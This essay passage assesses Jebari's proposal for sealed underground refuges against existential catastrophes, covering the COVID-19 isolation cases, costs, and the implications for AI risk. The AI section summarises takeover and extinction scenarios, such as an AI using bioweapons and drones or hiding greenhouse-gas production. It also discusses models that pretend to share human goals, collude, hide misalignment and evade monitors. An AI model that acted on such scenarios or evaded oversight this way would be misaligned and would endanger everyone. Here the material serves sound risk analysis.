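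Going outside would be far riskier, because even the best protective suits let in about 1 particle in 50,000. The residents would also need electricity, spare parts and, after the first year, more food. Jebari's refuge would solve some of these problems with its own reactor and farm. He also advises using a confined aquifer, and the shelter designers recommend old groundwater for the same reason. However, the designers expect mirror bacteria to spread slowly enough for people to put up shelters after the alarm is raised. Mirror bacteria are therefore a stronger reason to have sealed shelters than to keep people in them at all times.

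### Helping other survivors to rebuild

According to Turchin and Green, Jebari later made a broader case for refuges at a 2017 workshop in Gothenburg. He said that even if many people survived elsewhere, refuges would also be important for passing on culture and as places where survivors could gather. This brings him closer to Beckstead, who thinks the best case for refuges is that they could help in food crises and social collapse. After a collapse, a refuge's residents might be the only well-organised group with skills, food and equipment in one place.

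Beckstead expects more than 1 in 10,000 people to survive a collapse of this kind, which is over 800,000 out of eight billion. The 150 refuge residents would be at most about 1 in 5,000 of the survivors, so to make a difference they would have to know or organise something that the others could not.

A gathering place also has to be easy to find, whereas Jebari wants his refuge to be remote and secret. Secrecy may not last. The US government hid a bunker for Congress under a resort in West Virginia until a journalist exposed it in 1992. Residents could announce themselves by radio once the danger had passed, but this might attract the hostile or infected groups that Jebari hoped to avoid.

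In a later talk, *Civilization re-emerging after a catastrophic collapse*, Jebari (2019) argues that agriculture is a more robust achievement than industry. Many societies took up farming independently, but industrialisation began only once, although China and Bengal had many of the usual ingredients. Survivors might therefore return to farming but never industrialise again. That could count as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived, and a refuge with engineers and manuals might prevent it. Beckstead mentions a similar view from the economic historian Joel Mokyr, but adds that survivors who knew modern science might still fail to rebuild an advanced civilisation.

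The historical evidence is weaker than it looks because industry spread from Europe within decades, leaving other societies little time to develop it independently, whereas farming began independently in different places, sometimes thousands of years apart. Survivors would also know that aircraft and power stations are possible, and they would have the ruins to study. Vaniver thinks that reading our records might shorten their return to modern technology by centuries or more. If written knowledge matters most, though, a government could store durable copies in hundreds of places for much less than the price of a refuge.

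### China and Western Australia during COVID-19

Seth Baum, whose standards for isolated refuges resemble Jebari's, later found support for the idea in China and Western Australia. According to *Pandemic Refuges*, a summary from Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), he and the geographer Vanessa Adams studied the two places during the first two years of COVID-19. Both kept the virus rare while their residents lived fairly normal lives.

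From March 2020 to January 2022, China had an estimated 1,358 COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people, compared with 98,556 in the United States and 142,365 in India, according to *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* from the Society for Risk Analysis. India's figure exceeds 100,000 because people can catch the virus more than once. Western Australia's figure was 48.8, but it counts only official cases, so it is not directly comparable.

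China has the world's longest land border, so a pandemic refuge need not be an island. Baum and Adams found that both places had centralised government, could isolate themselves and strongly wanted to keep the virus out. Both also kept up extensive trade. Baum finds this encouraging, because a refuge that trades can support people elsewhere during the pandemic. On a smaller scale, New Caledonia and American Samoa had no deaths from the 1918 flu, which Turchin and Green attribute to effective quarantine.

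These cases differ from a sealed refuge in several ways. Both governments acted after they knew about the virus, but a microbe that spread silently for months could already have been inside by then. Trade is also a possible route for infection. Finally, the protection was temporary, whereas Jebari wants his refuge to last for decades. While the study was under peer review, China was struggling to contain the Omicron variant and Western Australia decided to open its borders.

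COVID-19 also falls short of most published definitions of a global catastrophe. Governments might try much harder to keep out a disease that killed most of the people it infected, or their institutions might break down. With enough warning of a pandemic, a whole region with farms, factories and millions of people would probably be a better refuge than an underground shelter for 150. The region would offer much less protection than the shelter against worldwide fallout or bacteria in the soil.

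### Who would pay for a refuge

Even if a refuge would work, people alive today have little selfish reason to pay for it. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, class refuges as "pure longtermist goods", which do little for the present generation but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify funding them.

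Saving the residents' lives would not by itself justify the cost of the refuge. Government agencies value saving a life by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, which makes saving all 150 residents worth about $1.8 billion. Jebari's upper estimate for building the refuge is $20 billion, about 11 times as much, and this comparison assumes that the catastrophe is certain to happen and the refuge certain to work. Even at $2 billion, the price of the submarine he uses for comparison, the refuge would cost slightly more than the lives it saved were worth.

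Preventing catastrophes does much better on the same test. Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume, based on their own judgement, that it would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Using a lower value of $7 million per life and a steep discount for delay, they put the benefit to Americans at $646 billion or more. The package could pass the test because it protects everyone, not just the residents of a refuge.

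Shulman and Thornley suggest another way to pay for refuges. Governments already sometimes count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, such as protecting wilderness they will never visit. If each American would give $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, which they consider enough to build extensive refuges. That would pay for the construction of one refuge in 12 years at Jebari's upper estimate, or in just over a year at the submarine's price.

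People may be open to the moral argument. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23 to 50 percent when researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences. But agreeing with a statement takes little effort, and Jebari's plan needs both money and people willing to live in refuges. When Vaniver asked about 25 people with an interest in shelters whether they would live in one or move their family into one, nobody raised a hand. Vaniver prefers an island farm, run under strict quarantine by young people doing national service. This would be much cheaper and more pleasant than a year underground, but it would lack the protection of rock and filtered air.

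Beckstead conjectures that the money would be better spent on biosecurity, nuclear security, skills and equipment for rebuilding, and ways of producing food quickly in a crisis. Biosecurity plans since 2025 have taken a similar direction, giving priority to protective equipment and to measures that keep germs out of ordinary homes and workplaces, such as air filters and ultraviolet light. A reusable respirator that filters out 99 percent of particles costs less than $50. For the price of Jebari's submarine, a government could buy 40 million of them, enough to protect the workers who keep power, water and hospitals running.

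People can use respirators without knowing which germ is coming, so respirators are robust in a narrower sense than Jebari's. They would do nothing about ruined harvests and little about radiation from cobalt fallout. Food stockpiles would help with a wider range of dangers, and Jebari himself calls decentralised stockpiles relatively cheap and probably effective. They would also feed people alive now, so a government could justify them without asking anyone to pay for the sake of future generations.

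## What the strategy implies for risk from AI

Jebari names pandemics, asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war, bioweapons and geoengineering as dangers to humanity, but he never mentions AI. Later authors have applied his ideas to AI, mostly in a sentence or two. The refuge and the engineering rules behind it need to be considered separately, because the rules might be a good guide to building AI safely even if a refuge were useless against a hostile AI.

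### Whether a refuge would help

Beckstead counts runaway AI among the catastrophes too destructive for refuges to help, because such a powerful hostile force could probably destroy any survivors easily. He doesn't argue for this at length, and he treats AI as a single kind of catastrophe.

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) give a fuller reason. They describe three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough that some people survive and rebuild. A refuge belongs to the last layer. A catastrophe can get through that layer by being everywhere at once, like a deadly gamma-ray burst, or by travelling with people, like a virus. A catastrophe can also get through because a deliberate actor, human or machine, tries to reach and kill everyone. They call this agency risk, and note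 that such an actor can anticipate people's plans for survival.

Filters and a sealed entrance work against a virus even if everyone knows where the refuge is, because a virus cannot search for a way in. An AI, however, could look for the refuge by going through reactor orders, building contracts and the bank records of former residents. Jebari's plan to draft new residents every year would create many such records.

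Cotton-Barratt and colleagues nevertheless cite Jebari's refuge as an example of a measure that may increase resilience against agency risk. They don't explain how it would work against an attacker who plans ahead, though it could plausibly help against a human group with limited reach. A working group that has drawn up plans for refuges makes the more modest claim that refuges could reduce existential risk from many "non-agentic sources".

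In 2025 a RAND team led by Michael Vermeer tried to work out whether an AI could kill everyone if it set out to. Vermeer summarises the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for counterexamples involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change.

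A refuge would help much more in some of these cases than in others. Launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors anyway, so a refuge would add little. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI's main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, so a refuge would make its task harder. The AI could also secretly arrange for the production of greenhouse gases powerful enough to make the whole Earth too hot for people. These gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, but Jebari planned for a few decades underground.

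Vermeer argues that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without people. The last matters most for refuges, since an AI that depended on human engineers might stop working before it found the last survivors. Existential Risk Observatory replies in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI in permanent control would not need to hurry and could have billions of years to carry out its plans. If so, 30 years underground would only postpone extinction, unless the AI broke down or changed its aims in the meantime.

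*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI uses quietly spreading biological weapons to kill almost everyone, and drones then kill the survivors in bunkers and on submarines. Jebari's refuge might well survive the biological weapons, which resemble the silent microbe he had in mind, but it has no defence against the drones.

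In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that the attack would go so smoothly. He expects defences to improve along with AI. Cleaner indoor air might cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, telling people immediately when they are infected by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. If their effects did not overlap, together they would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading.

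Buterin sets three conditions for such defences to succeed. The AI must not control all the authorities responsible for physical security, be able to hack every defence at once, or control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. Each condition rules out a way for the AI to defeat all the defences together. Jebari's barriers face the same problem when a shared cause can make them fail together.

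He also suggests that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI from attacking. This seems a better argument for protecting cities than for hiding 150 people. A surviving country could fight back, whereas an AI would risk little by putting off an attack on a refuge.

Many AI catastrophes would involve no such attacker. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish AI systems that pursue the wrong goals from harmful use by people, failures within organisations, and competition that leads to unsafe deployment. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, the virus could not search for a refuge, and the refuge would protect its residents as well as if the same virus had been designed without AI. In these cases AI strengthens the argument for refuges. If it doubled the chance of a pandemic that only people in a refuge would survive, the refuge would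 remove twice as much risk.

Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a catastrophe that need not kill anyone, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they permanently lose any real influence over the future. This could count as an existential risk, but a refuge would not help, because there would be no obvious moment to seal it and each year's residents would come out into the same world as everyone else.

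### Applying the engineering rules to AI systems

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also cite Jebari when they suggest that rules from engineering safety may help prevent "unseen" risks, which a fairly small group of people could trigger without knowing that harm might result. They class a hostile AI as an unseen risk, but only to the extent that nobody knows of an algorithm that could behave in this way. AI companies now publish long reports on how their systems might go wrong, so AI looks closer to what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call an accident risk, where people foresee the harm but do not intend it. It is therefore a poor example of a black swan extinction event. The engineering rules could still apply, because a known technology can fail in ways that nobody foresaw.

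A safety factor is hard to define for AI because nobody has a unit for the load. Sienicki and Sienicki express a similar idea as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control is people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop those systems. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is only shorthand. A ratio of the two, which would be equivalent to a safety factor, has the same problem.

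A developer can instead choose a warning level of capability below the level it considers dangerous. The distance between the two acts as a margin, provided that people can tell when a model has reached the warning level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that this may be difficult. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agrees with the AI company Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but thinks the models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. METR was unsure even with extensive private data, so developers could perhaps use up a margin before anyone was sure that they had.

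Safety barriers seem easier to apply, and both Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeal to defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the barriers would fail independently. They examine seven alignment techniques (methods of making AI systems behave as people intend) and consider which of seven general conditions could make each fail.

Three of the cheapest techniques have much in common. Developers can train a system on ratings from people, train it on ratings from another AI, or have a weaker supervisor train a stronger system. According to Dung and Mai, all three could fail under the same five conditions:

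- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The system learns early on to pretend that it shares human goals.
- Later training on a narrow task makes its behaviour worse in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

The two techniques that use AI ratings and weaker supervisors could also fail if AI systems colluded. Both techniques have the same six weaknesses, so neither makes up for the other's.

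Dung and Mai find debate and representation engineering a more promising pair. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers alter a system's internal activity. Debate might expose a system that was only pretending to share human goals, while representation engineering should still work in several conditions where debate could fail. They conclude that the two share only the last weakness on the list. But they knew of no state-of-the-art system that used debate, and they were unsure how much it would cost.

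They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. In their example, ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10, and always fail together, protect less than one technique that fails 1 time in 100. This supports Jebari's advice to make barriers as different as possible.

Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. Two techniques that share a weakness do not necessarily both fail whenever the condition that exposes it arises, so the comparison does not give the probability that both fail. It also leaves out monitoring and other controls that limit the harm a misaligned system can do. These controls are arguably closer to Jebari's refuge, which also has to work after prevention has failed.

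Controls of this kind play a large part in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist without its knowledge, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from more limited misalignment. The worst case would be a model with pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed, and Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would then prevent a catastrophe.

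Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

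Current AI safeguards work mainly because today's models are still limited. A more capable model might overcome several defences at once, since the same skills could help it hide misalignment during tests and avoid detection by monitors. Jebari's rules therefore give developers a reason to test their safeguards against much stronger models than those they use now.

### Dividing money between AI and other risks

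Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability that a particular risk causes extinction as:

p = c · g · e

Here c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Prevention lowers c, response lowers g, and resilience lowers e.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which one they can halve the most times. A probability close to 1 may be very hard to halve. For example, if a large asteroid caused a catastrophe, it would almost certainly be a global one. They would therefore spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food production, but not on stopping the damage from spreading. When each layer has a decent chance of stopping a risk and the budget is large, they recommend spending on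 all three, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer run out.

This rule is for comparing ways of reducing a single risk. Under it, a refuge looks like a poor defence against a hostile AI, for which e may be close to 1. A planner choosing between risks needs to compare how far p falls for each, which can give a different answer. In the invented figures below, the pandemic and the hostile AI both have c = 0.1 and g = 0.2, and a refuge changes only e.

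| Risk | e without refuge | e with refuge | p without refuge | p with refuge | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Hostile AI, if a refuge helps slightly | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Hostile AI, if a refuge does not help | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0 |

The refuge halves the risk from the pandemic. If it helps slightly against AI, it removes five times as much risk there, though this is only a small fraction of the total risk from AI. To match the benefit in the pandemic, it would only have to lower e for the hostile AI from 0.9 to 0.89, which means preventing extinction in 1 out of every 100 global AI catastrophes. Nobody has good enough evidence to tell a 1 in 100 chance from no chance, and if Beckstead is right that the AI could easily destroy any survivors, even 1 in 100 may be too much to expect.

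Prevention could achieve the same 0.001 reduction by lowering c for the hostile AI from 0.1 to about 0.094, a fairly small change. Halving c would remove 0.009. The formula does not show what resources either would require.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not say how to divide money between risks. They suggest extending their model to several risks at once, but a planner would then need to know how spending would change each probability.

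Doubts about the risk from AI may favour general measures. Scientific American reports that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 percent, but Vermeer's team was sceptical that such predictions are useful for policy. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, which would make extinction less likely whether or not AI was involved. These measures are in the spirit of Jebari's strategy because they do not require anyone to know in advance who or what will start the catastrophe.

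The opposite conclusion is that if AI accounts for a large share of the total risk, and refuges cannot reduce that share, more money should go to preventing AI catastrophes. How large the share must be depends on what the money can achieve. Let s be AI's share of all extinction risk. Suppose that a general programme would remove 10 percent of the other risks but none of the AI risk, while an AI programme at the same price would remove 5 percent of the AI risk. The AI programme removes more risk if:

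0.05s > 0.10(1 − s)

This is true if s is more than two thirds. If the AI programme removed only 1 percent of the AI risk, s would have to be more than about 91 percent. A large AI share therefore justifies the spending only if people also know how to reduce the AI risk. Doubt about the estimates does not settle the question either, because the true share could be higher or lower than the best guess.

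The argument from doubt seems to support pandemic defences more strongly than refuges. Surveillance and clean air could help against a virus from nature, a laboratory or a hostile AI, and could stop it before it became a global catastrophe. A refuge also protects against many kinds of catastrophe, but it is weakest against an intelligent opponent. Vermeer thinks AI safety research makes sense even for people who doubt that AI could cause extinction, because it would also reduce lesser harms that are more certain to occur. Reducing those harms would benefit people alive today, whereas refuges mainly benefit future generations.

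### Jebari and Lundborg on general agents

Jebari turned to AI a few years after his paper on refuges, publishing *The intelligence explosion revisited* with Joakim Lundborg in 2018. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020), they asked whether a narrow AI system could turn itself into a general agent, meaning one that can act in many different contexts. Their example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing board games.

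Their argument depends on a difference between beliefs and desires. An agent can acquire new beliefs by learning, but it can only derive new desires from ones it already has or get them from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. A general agent needs what they call productive desires, which can direct its behaviour across many contexts. They argue that an agent cannot derive productive desires from unproductive ones. AlphaZero could therefore become far better at board games without ever pursuing goals elsewhere.

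One could object that a system might seek more computing power to win more games, and that this would lead it into many other contexts. Sienicki and Sienicki note that resources can be useful to a system even if it does not value them for their own sake. Jebari and Lundborg could reply that AlphaZero's desires concern only the board, so nothing outside the game can help satisfy them. This seems right for AlphaZero, but less so for a system whose goal concerns the outside world.

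Jebari and Lundborg accept that people could create a general agent, and note that they examined only one of several routes to superintelligent AI. Their conclusion counts against a scenario in which general agency suddenly emerges from a board-game program.

Developers have since built much more general agents on purpose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), some agents can now recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, even when the work would take people weeks. These agents get their goals from training and the people who use them, which Jebari and Lundborg would count as outside influences. Their argument may therefore still be correct, but it offers little reassurance about agents that companies build deliberately.
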